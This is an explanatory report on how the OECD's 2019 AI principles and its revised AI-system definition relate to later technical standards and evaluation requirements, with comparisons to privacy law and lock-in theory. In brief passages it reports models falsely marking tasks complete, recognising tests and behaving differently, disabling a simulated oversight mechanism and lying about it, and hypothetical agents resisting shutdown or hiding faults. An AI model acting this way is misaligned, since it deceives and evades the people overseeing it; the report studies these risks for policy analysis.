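# Whether Early AI Principles Constrained or Enabled Later Technical Safety Standards

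## What AI principles, technical standards and evaluation requirements are

AI principles are short, general statements of how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Between 2019 and 2024, governments and international bodies adopted several widely cited sets of them, usually without legal force. Technical standards and evaluation requirements followed. The standards set out terms, processes or measurable requirements, while evaluation requirements oblige developers to test models for stated properties. Some of this later work concerns dangers that the first drafters barely mentioned, such as models that deceive their testers or that people can no longer shut down. The early wording may have either kept those dangers out of the standards or left room for them.

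Under the fourth principle of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and should pose no unreasonable risks. The Recommendation comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy states. Nobody can check a product against this principle as written, because the Recommendation leaves others to decide which risks are unreasonable and who should look for them.

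*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers and operators to design their systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. Developers must also test every model they release as part of a security assessment. The standard uses "shall" for these requirements and "should" for recommendations, such as using independent security testers. An auditor can ask to see the test records, but these clauses set no pass mark, and two firms could run quite different tests and both conform.

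A laboratory can go further and produce a score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research by a large international group of experts, gives the example of a test called Lazy Checklist. Testers give a model a list of unrealistic tasks and check whether it falsely marks them complete. In one run with OpenAI's o3, the model's written reasoning included a suspicion that the odd tasks were a test, so even a precise score may not carry over to ordinary use. The test falls under the OECD's principle in the sense that a model that falsely reports finishing its work is hardly robust or safe. But nobody could have derived the test from the principle, and a firm could meet both ETSI clauses without running it.

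### Who writes them and how far they bind

The OECD's principles took about a year. Its digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group. More than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, civil society and universities joined it and met four times, and ministers adopted the finished text in May 2019. An OECD recommendation is soft law: it carries political weight and an expectation that governments will do their best, but no court enforces it. The OECD counts 47 adherents. The main sets of principles from these years are:

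- April 2019: the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI publishes *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, with seven requirements.
- May 2019: the OECD adopts its Recommendation, with five principles and five recommendations to governments.
- June 2019: an expert committee under China's science ministry issues eight governance principles for responsible AI.
- November 2021: UNESCO's member states adopt the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.
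- October 2023: the G7 agrees a code of conduct, with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI systems.
- February 2024: ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, publishes its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*.

Technical standards come from bodies such as ETSI, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Companies, governments and other interested parties send experts, who work by consensus. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) defends the time this takes as necessary for broad agreement, but concedes that standards often lag behind the technology. Standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. The EU gives firms a strong reason to follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, because a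 provider who follows one is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews the finished standard against the law and then submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal.

How long a standard takes to write depends heavily on what its drafters start with. ETSI published a first version of its AI security requirements in April 2025 and the full European Standard that December. It was able to start from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which British officials released that January when they were already planning for an ETSI standard.

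The harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act have progressed far more slowly. The Commission requested them in May 2023, over a year before the Act's publication, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible, missed it. The new deadline was August 2026 according to the Council of the EU, but August 2025 according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then, one harmonised standard was out, on quality management, and the rest were still in development, even though CEN and CENELEC had shortened the process. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that they would skip the final vote on any draft that did well in consultation, a measure it called exceptional and temporary.

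Evaluation requirements can rest on a statute or on a promise. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks and go into many products) to assess and reduce systemic risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written by independent experts appointed by the European Commission, makes model evaluations part of that assessment. The Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but a provider that declines to use it still has the duties in the Act. In 2023, seven AI developers promised the White House that they would red-team their models, meaning attack them in search of flaws, but no such statute backed that promise, which the law firm Freshfields recounts in *EU AI Act unpacked #12* (2024).

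Developers may test an AI system with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Lawmakers can require testing before a useful benchmark exists.

### How a principle reaches a standard

The plainest route from principles to standards is copying, especially of definitions. Under the OECD's current definition, an AI system works towards "explicit or implicit objectives". EU lawmakers put that phrase into the AI Act, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard that went out for consultation in May 2026, uses the Act's definition with two small edits. In December 2025, ETSI instead repeated word for word the definition in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which includes "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD had dropped in November 2023. So two European documents issued less than six months apart define AI systems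 in wording from different periods. Freshfields traces the definitions in the AI Act, the US risk management framework and an ISO/IEC management standard to the OECD, and the OECD claims a similar reach. These accounts are fair about where the definitions came from, but they leave out which version each text used, and that could matter for frontier risks.

Drafters can also use an existing list of headings to structure a longer text. ETSI's standard takes its arrangement from the British code, with thirteen numbered principles and provisions under each. It still contains a remark about what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers, although its drafters were no longer writing a voluntary code. Reusing headings saves time, but someone who wants to add a risk that has no heading must first argue for a new one or find an existing one broad enough to include it.

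A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another. ISO/IEC included one in an annex that pairs the stages of its AI life cycle with the OECD's. That annex is informative, so it sets no requirements. By contrast, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management has an annex that relates the standard to the requirements of the AI Act, and firms will use it to see which legal duties the standard covers. Crosswalks need some caution as evidence of influence, because anyone can draw one up after both texts are finished, and two documents that match line by line may have been written independently.

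A formal request to a standards body does more than the other routes to fix a standard's scope. The Commission's 2023 request concerned high-risk AI systems, and the draft standard on risk management follows from it. CEN-CENELEC based the draft on the principles of product safety and limited it to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers assess those risks against the system's intended purpose (the use for which they supply it) and reasonably foreseeable misuse. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026 and pointed to the Code of Practice instead. The OECD also recommends that governments promote global technical standards, but it sets no deadline and names no committee.

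Finally, a government can give a new institution a mandate, along with staff and a budget, to work on some risks and not others. The Korean AI safety institute's mandate includes loss of control, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation works mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). Both countries are OECD members and subscribe to the same principles, so the OECD's wording probably did not cause the difference between the two mandates.

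### The risks at issue

Frontier risks are severe risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The risk that a model helps someone with weapons or cyberattacks is the easiest to explain. Autonomy, deception and loss of control need more careful explanation, partly because some of the same words already had other meanings in AI principles.

System autonomy is the degree to which an AI system can learn or act without human involvement. The OECD uses this sense when it defines AI systems as varying in their "levels of autonomy". A page later, it lists the "autonomy of individuals", a person's freedom to run their own life, among the values that developers should respect. A search for the word will therefore find both meanings, and a principle that protects individual autonomy may not cover the hazards of system autonomy at all. ISO/IEC use a much stricter definition, under which a system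 is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. They call a system under any such constraint "heteronomous". By that definition, a software agent that works alone all night is not autonomous if its owner monitors it and can stop it.

Deception by a model is behaviour that leads people to false beliefs about its actions, abilities or aims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar definition, based on observable outputs and their effects, without assuming what, if anything, the system experiences. In one set of laboratory tests, researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. People can also use AI to deceive other people, for instance with a forged video. The OECD's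 passage on disinformation "amplified by AI" covers this separate problem, which needs different rules. Requiring publishers to label synthetic video, for example, does not address models that misreport their own work.

Loss of control has no settled definition. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code has a less demanding definition. It covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists deception and self-replication among the possible sources (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). A model that resisted modification for a week before its developer succeeded might meet the Code's definition but fall far short of the report's. *The Loss of Control Playbook*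 (2025) searched AI research and other safety-critical industries for a common, usable definition and found none, although California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code both depend on the term.

Experts also disagree about how likely loss of control is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates the scenarios as weakly plausible but still worth monitoring. A definition that does not depend on catastrophe is more useful for comparing documents, since a standard can require a working off-switch without addressing catastrophic risk. This report therefore uses "loss of control" to mean a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

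### Four possible findings

An early principle can stand in four relations to a later standard's treatment of a frontier risk.

| Finding | What happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Drafters wanted to cover the risk and the inherited wording stopped them | A drafting record in which a committee turns down a proposal because a definition or heading excludes it |
| Delayed | Coverage had to wait until someone amended the earlier text | A proposal, an amendment and then coverage, in that order of dates |
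| Permitted | The wording left room for the risk, and something else decided whether drafters used it | Coverage under an unamended heading, or a gap that a rival cause explains |
| Prompted | The principle gave drafters their reason to cover the risk | A record that cites the principle, and no such coverage where comparable drafters lacked it |

Inherited text is the easiest evidence to find, but it proves the least. ETSI's old definition, for example, refers to "human-defined objectives", which doesn't fit well with a model that pursues an aim nobody gave it. The standard also has no provision on models that deceive their developers, but ETSI set out to write a cybersecurity standard, and that scope would explain the gap under any definition.

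Drafting records would show more about whether a principle influenced a standard, but standards committees keep most of their working papers private. Amendment dates are public and are most useful for ruling out influence. If a standard covered a risk before the OECD revised its principle, the revision cannot be the reason the standard covered it.

The principles still need to be compared with four rival causes that come up repeatedly: who sat on the committee, the logic of product safety law, politics, and the lack of measurement methods. Product safety law is built around a product's intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no particular purpose, so a standard based on that law would fit it badly whatever the OECD had written in 2019. The lack of measurement methods can be just as limiting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that benchmarks stop separating models once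 most of them score near the top, and that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Even a committee free to choose any wording might have had no reliable test for deception to include.

"Permitted" is the easiest of the four findings to support, because a vague enough sentence permits almost anything. "Blocked" and "prompted" need better evidence, because they are claims about what drafters would have done if the principles had been worded differently.

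## Why vague principles might help or hinder later standards

Lawyers, economists and philosophers were arguing about loose wording and early choices long before AI principles existed. Some think loose wording lets people act together when they would otherwise stay deadlocked. Others expect it to hide disputes that break out later, or expect early categories to become too hard to change. It is also possible that hardly anyone uses the principles. Each of these views implies something about where frontier risks should appear in later standards, so the cases can provide evidence for or against it.

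### Agreement without shared reasons

People can accept the same rule for different reasons. Some want the law to protect endangered species because they think humans owe something to nature, and others because a species might yield a medicine. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an incompletely theorised agreement and considers it important to any democracy whose citizens disagree about basic values.

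Sunstein distinguishes agreement on general principles from agreement on particular outcomes. People who favour racial equality may still disagree about affirmative action. Judges with no common theory of punishment may agree that a 60 mph speed limit makes sense and that it applies to the driver in front of them. Sunstein mainly defends agreement on outcomes. AI principles are agreements of the general kind, and people who never joined those agreements do much of the important work of applying them. Legislators, for instance, agree on a phrase such as "a margin of safety" and leave others to decide how wide the margin should be.

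So Sunstein's theory supports AI principles less directly than it first appears. ETSI's requirement that developers test every model they release is closer to the kind of agreement he describes, since people worried about data theft and people worried about loss of control could both vote for it. But a general phrase can still help start an institution, and Sunstein thinks some large regulatory agencies would not exist without one.

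In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) apply the idea to AI policy. Researchers seemed divided between those concerned with present harms and those concerned with the long-term effects of much more capable systems. Stix and Maas propose that the two groups cooperate on selected policies, each for its own reasons. They also warn that such agreements can be brittle and may get no further than vague principles.

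If this argument is right, drafters should have been able to cover deception or loss of control under an old heading such as "robust, secure and safe" without first amending it. Standards based on the same principle should also differ depending on who wrote them, because the principle leaves so much for others to decide. Finding frontier risks covered under an old heading would only modestly support the argument, while finding a committee that wanted to cover such a risk but had to wait for an amendment would count against it.

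Principles may also matter without anyone turning them into rules. "Do no harm" can't settle whether assisted suicide is ever right, but it affects how doctors see a problem. Respect for patient autonomy likewise helped displace the older assumption that the doctor knows best. If AI principles influence engineers in the same way, we would expect some laboratories to have begun testing for deception before any standard required it, and their staff to describe the work in the language of the principles.

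The limited experimental evidence does not encourage this hope. *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) cites a 2018 study in which McNamara and colleagues asked software engineering students and professional developers to respond to vignettes. Some participants saw a code of ethics and others didn't, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between their responses to any vignette. Reading a code once is very different from years of medical training, though, so the study is better evidence against a quick effect than against a slow one.

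### Agreement on words only

The same vagueness can be a problem. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI, and argued that they agreed less than they appeared to. Philosophers call "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts because people can disagree about what they mean, sincerely and for good reasons. The disagreement becomes clear only when someone tries to apply the concepts in practice.

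Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that guidelines converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Stix (2021), in *Actionable Principles for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, cites an analysis in which over 81% of such documents recommended safety and security in some form, but notes that people and societies differ over how safe is safe enough.

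Medicine also has vague principles, and they seem to work tolerably well. Mittelstadt attributes this to conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe their patients a duty of loyalty, whereas a company's developers answer to shareholders. Medicine also has centuries of professional norms, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and bodies that can punish doctors who ignore them. On this account, "do no harm" depends heavily on the ethics committees and licensing boards that support it.

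Mittelstadt adds that broad support for a principle does not carry over to the requirements people later derive from it, because each step involves a new choice that needs its own defence. If a standards committee disagrees about whether every AI agent needs an off-switch that works mid-task, citing the OECD principles will not settle the matter, because both sides can accept that systems should be safe.

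Principles also conflict with one another. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) cite a UK House of Lords committee that declared it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that substantially affects someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. But some algorithms that cannot give a full explanation diagnose illnesses more accurately than doctors, and patients might reasonably choose the better diagnosis. A standard that ignores such conflicts may set an unrealistic requirement, or protect one value at the expense of another. Whittlestone and colleagues worry that principles look like the result of a debate that has only been postponed.

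If they are right, the postponed debate should resume in the standards committee, either stalling drafts over the meaning of broad words or leading drafters to avoid the dispute by repeating the principle in slightly longer form. Gornet (2025) reports something like the second outcome in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a thesis based on an analysis of 436 AI ethics charters and interviews with experts on the CEN-CENELEC committee writing the standards for the EU's AI Act. The thesis concludes that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by staying general, so that their standards "loop back to ethics charters". Gornet last updated it in March 2025, before the main standards were ready. Gornet also blames the attempt to cover every kind of AI system in one set of requirements, a difficulty that better wording in 2019 would not have removed.

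Optimists and pessimists disagree in large part because optimists compare a vague principle with no agreement at all, while pessimists compare it with a specific rule and see a missed chance. Whittlestone and colleagues mention one kind of specific commitment, companies' promises not to develop technology for autonomous weapons. Outsiders can hold a company to such a promise, but it covers a single sector and has many opponents. Principles covering distant risks also existed by 2019. The Asilomar principles of 2017 dealt with long-term issues, and several thousand AI researchers and others had signed them. Nobody can know whether governments would have signed anything similar.

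### Who interprets the principles

Constitutions contain some very vague phrases, and courts have applied them to inventions the drafters never imagined. Taddeo and colleagues compare AI principles with constitutional principles. Judges can read the same clause by different methods, such as asking what the drafters meant or what purpose the clause serves, and can reach opposite results. Taddeo and colleagues say it is still unclear which method works best for AI principles, or whether defence and healthcare need different methods.

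They propose their own method for defence, using the British defence ministry's AI principles as their example. An independent board, with members from the affected groups as well as technical and legal experts, first decides how finely to divide the life cycle of an AI system into stages. It then works out what each principle requires at each stage, and finally sets criteria for balancing principles that conflict. The first step can decide the outcome, because a board that uses too few stages may miss a risk, while one that uses too many makes the guidance unwieldy. For example, a life cycle that stopped at deployment would not cover a model that changes its behaviour after release.

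Taddeo and colleagues want the board to be independent because people who interpret principles for themselves may choose the most convenient reading. They also object to institutions leaving interpretation to individual employees, who may lack the time and expertise to weigh one principle against another.

If standards depend mostly on how principles are interpreted, their coverage of frontier risks should depend more on who interprets the principles than on the text. Bodies with the same principles but different mandates can be expected to cover different risks, as the Korean and American AI institutes do. The comparison with constitutions fails in one important way, because no court can overrule a narrow reading of the OECD's AI principles and bind others to its decision, as a constitutional court can with a clause. A standards committee that reads "safe" to mean "secure against hackers"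 can therefore keep that reading for as long as its members like.

### When early choices become expensive to change

Economists call it lock-in when an early choice persists because later choices depend on it. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to the 1860s and 1870s, when an American inventor rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. By the mid-1890s, manufacturers could build typewriters that didn't need the layout, but the industry was settling on it anyway.

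David gives three reasons. First, a typist's training and a machine were each worth more when their layouts matched. Second, the layout became cheaper to use as more people adopted it, because employers could find trained typists and typists could find machines. Third, typists who had learned QWERTY could not easily unlearn it, but manufacturers could change their keys at little cost, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

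The economist W. Brian Arthur put the general idea into a simple model, and Puffert's *Path dependence* illustrates it with numbers. People choose one after another between two techniques, A and B. Some initially value A at 10 and B at 8, while the rest value A at 8 and B at 10. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technique add 1 to its value for everyone. At first, the lead depends on who happens to come along. But once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who initially preferred B do better with A, so everyone chooses it from then on.

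In another version of the model, everyone has the same preferences and the outcome is worse. Technique A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B is worth 4 and gains 3. B would be the more valuable technique beyond 30 adoptions, but nobody adopts it because the first person chooses A, which gives each later person even more reason to choose A. A heading for loss of control might have been like B in 2019. It would have been of little use to a committee without the tests, auditors or specialists to support it, and more useful once many others had adopted it.

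The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that if some people can see that B will be better, they can coordinate, or a supplier can sell B at a loss until it catches on. They also doubt the standard example. David had cited US Navy experiments in which typists were so much faster on the rival Dvorak keyboard that retraining them paid for itself within ten days of subsequent work. Liebowitz and Margolis judged those experiments dubious and pointed to studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Puffert replies that people often have to choose a new technique before anyone knows how good it will be, and thinks Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of how typing schools spread QWERTY.

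This criticism applies with some force to standards. Typists in the 1890s had no forum for agreeing on a keyboard, but a standards committee exists to help its members coordinate, and it can revise what it publishes. The OECD changed its definition of an AI system in 2023, apparently without great difficulty. Changes are probably harder to make later, once auditors have checklists, firms have certificates, and agencies have hired staff for some categories of harm but not others. Agencies also count incidents by those categories, so a risk without a category may look rarer than it is.

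If lock-in occurs, old wording should therefore last longest where the most other things depend on it, and frontier risks should enter through new documents or institutions while the old headings stay unchanged. Showing lock-in also requires evidence that someone wanted a change and found it too difficult, since an old heading may have lasted because it was good enough.

### Principles that went unused

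Stix found that clear shifts in government policy traceable to a set of AI principles were "few and far between". She looked for concrete signs, such as a law that echoed a passage of the principles or a policy that followed from one of their recommendations. Her main exception was the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, whose seven requirements formed the basis for the European Commission's first legislative plans for high-risk AI. Stix published this in February 2021, when most of the principles were less than two years old, and acknowledged that it might be too early to judge them. Her finding is a fair assessment of their first two years, but it can't show how they affected standards that nobody had started to write.

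The paper's main purpose is to explain how principles could become more usable. Stix recommends that drafters first assess the context, including the state of the technology, the public's understanding of it and existing law. They should consult outsiders before, during and after the drafting, and publish tools along with the principles. The EU's expert group did much of this. It asked for public comments on a draft, and after publication it tested its assessment list through two surveys and 50 interviews with companies, each lasting a day. Critics still accused the guidelines of "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics to hold off regulation.

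Stix's recommendations would probably have helped more with familiar harms than with frontier risks. A landscape assessment records what the technology can do at the time. A 2019 assessment could have included biased hiring software in commercial use, but not a deployed model that recognised its safety tests and behaved differently in them. Consultation after publication looks more promising, because it gives drafters a chance to revisit a text when the technology has changed.

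If principles have little effect, standards should begin to cover frontier risks in response to a new statute, a serious incident or a jump in capability, regardless of what the older principles cover. Committees that worked without principles should cover much the same risks as committees that started from the OECD principles. A reference to the principles in a standard's preamble is weak evidence against this view, because drafters can add references and crosswalks after they write the requirements.

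### The OECD's privacy guidelines

AI principles are too recent to show what happens to such texts over several decades, but the OECD's guidelines on privacy and the movement of personal data across borders are older. The OECD adopted them in September 1980, also as a non-binding recommendation. Their eight basic principles are collection limitation, data quality, purpose specification, use limitation, security safeguards, openness, individual participation and accountability.

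The OECD revised the guidelines in 2013, by which time the web, smartphones and targeted advertising had transformed the handling of personal data. It left all eight principles unchanged. Elsewhere in the document, it added calls for organisations to run privacy management programmes and report serious data breaches, and for governments to set up enforcement authorities and national privacy strategies. The experts who prepared the revision thought the principles still struck a sound balance, although some questions about purpose specification and use limitation remained open. Lock-in would produce this pattern, but so would principles broad enough to need no change. The experts' stated reason favours the second explanation.

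The guidelines influenced European law less directly than the similar wording suggests. Sweden, West Germany and France all had data protection laws before 1980. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was working on a treaty at the same time as the OECD was working on its guidelines, and the two were in contact. The treaty, Convention 108, opened for signature in January 1981 and binds the states that ratify it. According to its text, the EU's 1995 data protection directive gave substance to the Convention's principles. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, replaced the directive. Most of what the GDPR shares with the OECD's text could have come from the Convention or national laws.

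Accountability is the principle most likely to be the OECD's own contribution. It makes whoever controls the data answerable for following the other principles. Neither Convention 108 in its original form nor the 1995 directive had a principle under that name. In 2010 the EU's data protection authorities proposed one, citing the 1980 guidelines as a precedent, and the GDPR later included it. By then other frameworks also contained the idea, so the OECD's text may have been only one of several influences. Even so, European regulators were able to use a short principle written 30 years earlier.

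Purpose limitation has been harder to apply. Under the 1980 guidelines, an organisation should specify its purposes by the time it collects the data, and then use the data only for those purposes or for others "not incompatible" with them. In large-scale data analysis, analysts often gather the data first and look for uses later. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argued in 2017 that the GDPR was incompatible with big data, partly for this reason. An analyst searching for unexpected patterns can't describe them in advance, and asking millions of people for new consent is seldom practical.

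Zarsky is right about the mismatch, but "not incompatible" left European lawmakers and regulators a good deal of room to decide which new uses to allow. The 1995 directive allowed further use for historical, statistical or scientific purposes, subject to safeguards, and the GDPR kept a similar allowance. The GDPR also lists factors for judging whether a new purpose is compatible, including its link to the old one, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the people concerned. In 2013 the EU's data protection authorities had already distinguished analysis that looks for general trends from analysis that leads to decisions about particular people. They thought the first could be compatible with the original purpose if organisations kept it separate from such decisions, but the second would almost always need consent.

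Purpose limitation fits statistical research much better than open-ended profiling of individuals. The poor fit with profiling may not be a defect, because the principle was meant to restrict the reuse of personal data. But it does create uncertainty, since each organisation has to argue that its own reuse is compatible with the original purpose and may learn only later that a regulator disagrees. The principle lasted because legislators added exceptions and regulators with legal powers explained how to apply it. The OECD's wording permitted this, but the work took decades and depended on institutions that the 1980 guidelines could not create.

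## The OECD definition of an AI system, 2019 to 2026

The OECD has changed its definition of an AI system, so rules written before the change can be compared with those written after it. Its privacy principles don't allow this comparison because they never changed. The first version of the definition, from May 2019, referred to "human-defined objectives". By the time the OECD removed the phrase in November 2023, drafters had copied it into an American statute, an international standard and the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. The phrase looks like a possible obstacle to covering frontier risks, because a strict reader might conclude that a system pursuing a goal nobody gave it isn't an AI system at all. Such a system is close to what people fear from loss of control.

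### The edits of November 2023

In 2019, the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a collection of AI definitions, reproduces the full text. The OECD later revised the definition and gave a reason for each edit.

| 2019 | November 2023 | Reason for the edit |
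|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Developers may program objectives directly, or a system may acquire them through rules or learning |
| No mention of input | The system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | People or machines may supply the rules and data that a system works from |
| Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" | Generative AI falls under the Recommendation |
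| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too, and other international texts use "physical" |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Varying levels of "autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems continue to change after release |

Only the edits on objectives and adaptiveness matter much for frontier risks. Adding the word "content" did not widen the scope, because the OECD regards text, images and video as a subset of the outputs it had already listed. The edit on objectives was more substantial. The OECD says an objective can be implicit when a system is "capable of learning new objectives", and gives ChatGPT as one example. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating human writing and partly from human feedback on its answers, not through explicit programming.

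OECD members were already preparing a five-year report on the whole Recommendation, but decided to update the definition without waiting for it. According to the OECD, its digital policy committee approved a draft on 16 October 2023 and the Council adopted it on 8 November. Members were responding partly to generative AI, and they also wanted to align the definition with rules under discussion in the EU and Japan. The OECD said it expected this alignment to strengthen its own position in AI governance.

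### What the OECD means by an objective

The new definition doesn't explain what an implicit objective is, so the OECD published an explanatory memorandum in 2024. The OECD's *What is AI?*, a post that introduces the memorandum, lists its four kinds of objective:

- **Explicit and human-defined.** A developer writes the objective into the system, as in many game-playing programs.
- **Implicit in rules.** A driving system may have a rule to stop at red lights, although nothing in its code mentions avoiding accidents.
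- **Implicit in training data.** A language model learns to imitate human writing, and its engineers may not know what objectives the data contain.
- **Not fully known in advance.** A recommender system gradually learns what its users prefer.

The driving system would have met the 2019 definition easily, since a person wrote the rule and knew its purpose. The language model fits the 2019 wording less easily, because engineers can hardly have defined objectives in the data that they don't know about. The OECD gives no example of a system that works against its developer, but a model could acquire an objective to do so from its training without anyone noticing.

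The memorandum adds that some systems develop implicit sub-objectives and sometimes set objectives for other systems. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to keep a website online. The agent might start to avoid its own shutdown, because it can't keep the site online once it is switched off. The danger comes from this sub-objective, which the company did not define. *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, a news article published soon after the change, reports that an earlier draft of the memorandum also noted that outputs may diverge from a system's explicit objectives.

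The memorandum also describes system autonomy as something people delegate. That description suits a trading program whose owner leaves it running overnight better than it suits a model that takes permissions nobody gave it.

Adaptiveness has more direct consequences for testing. Some systems continue to learn in use, and companies that deploy a model may fine-tune it, which can change its behaviour considerably. The OECD's post warns that later adaptation may invalidate the assurances about safety and performance obtained at release. A regulator would then need assurance about every future version, whatever data the system encounters, which the post calls "considerably more difficult" than assuring a system that stays the same. It suggests running automated tests as part of the adaptation process, so that a system certified as fair does not become biased later.

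This warning appears in the post but not in the published memorandum, and the post carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the OECD's official views. A standards committee working only from the official texts would therefore have found the word "adaptiveness" without this argument for repeated testing.

### Who copied the phrase and who dropped it

The US Congress put the 2019 wording into the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021. The wording appears in the 2024 U.S. Code, under *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, and is unchanged in a copy from August 2026.

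The same Act required NIST, the US standards agency, to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, published in January 2023, cites the OECD's 2019 Recommendation and ISO/IEC's terminology standard as the sources of its definition. Both sources refer to human-defined objectives, but NIST wrote only "a given set of objectives". It dropped the qualifier ten months before the OECD did, while carrying out a statute that contained it. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, then used NIST's version in its *Glossary of Terms*.

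The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act also referred to human-defined objectives. In December 2022, the EU's member states deleted "human-defined" from their version and added that a system "infers" how to achieve its objectives. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 referred to "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD's definition of November 2023 included both inference and explicit or implicit objectives, and the final Act of 2024 follows that definition closely. The EU and the OECD probably influenced each other. According to *OECD's Revised AI Definition*, members of the Parliament had tried to anticipate the OECD's revision, which was already under way.

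The same article reports that EU negotiators paused their talks on the definition until the OECD had finished. This pause is the closest thing to a delay in the phrase's history, but it held up one definition rather than coverage of a risk. It can't have lasted long, because the negotiators had seen the OECD's new text by mid-October 2023 and reached political agreement on the whole Act that December.

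In *Jerry Sheehan's speech at AI Standards Hub Global Summit* (2025), the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation credited the OECD's definition with informing the American Act, the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. He also argued that standards can make legal systems more compatible only if the standards rest on shared concepts, including a common idea of what AI is. The three texts share an origin, but the American Act uses the 2019 wording and the two European texts use the 2023 wording. UNESCO avoided this problem in 2021 by declining to fix a definition.

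American states have also copied the phrase "human-defined objectives". MultiState's *What Is AI?* cites a Michigan bill that uses the 2019 definition. Texts on the New York State Senate's website show the phrase in a law on state agencies' use of AI and in a bill on algorithmic discrimination. The bill's original print referred to "explicit and implicit objectives", but the amended print replaced this with the older phrase. The sponsors may have wanted to match federal law, since the amended definition also follows the federal statute in mentioning machine-based and human-based inputs.

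### ISO/IEC's terminology standard

The phrase also remains in ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which sets out terms and concepts for other standards to use. It defines an AI system as an "engineered system" that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives".

The standard's drafters changed the OECD's definition in two ways. They listed "content" among the outputs 16 months before the OECD did, and they replaced the OECD's levels of autonomy with "varying levels of automation", probably because they had reserved "autonomy" for systems that can change their own goal or domain of use without outside control. A coding agent that gave up fixing a fault, began hiding it and evaded everyone who tried to stop it would count as autonomous in this sense. The standard therefore uses "autonomy" for something close to loss of control, while most other documents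 use it for something far more ordinary.

The two definitions are hard to reconcile. If an AI system works only for human-defined objectives, a system that changes its own goal without oversight seems to stop being an AI system once it becomes autonomous. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, because on the same page they define an AI agent as an automated entity that acts "to achieve its goals", without requiring that a person set those goals.

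The old phrase also did not stop ISO/IEC from writing about control or change. ISO/IEC included a clause on the controllability of AI systems, defined continuous learning as training that takes place while a system is operating, and included stages for continuous validation and re-evaluation in its life cycle. It published all of this more than a year before the OECD added "adaptiveness" to its definition.

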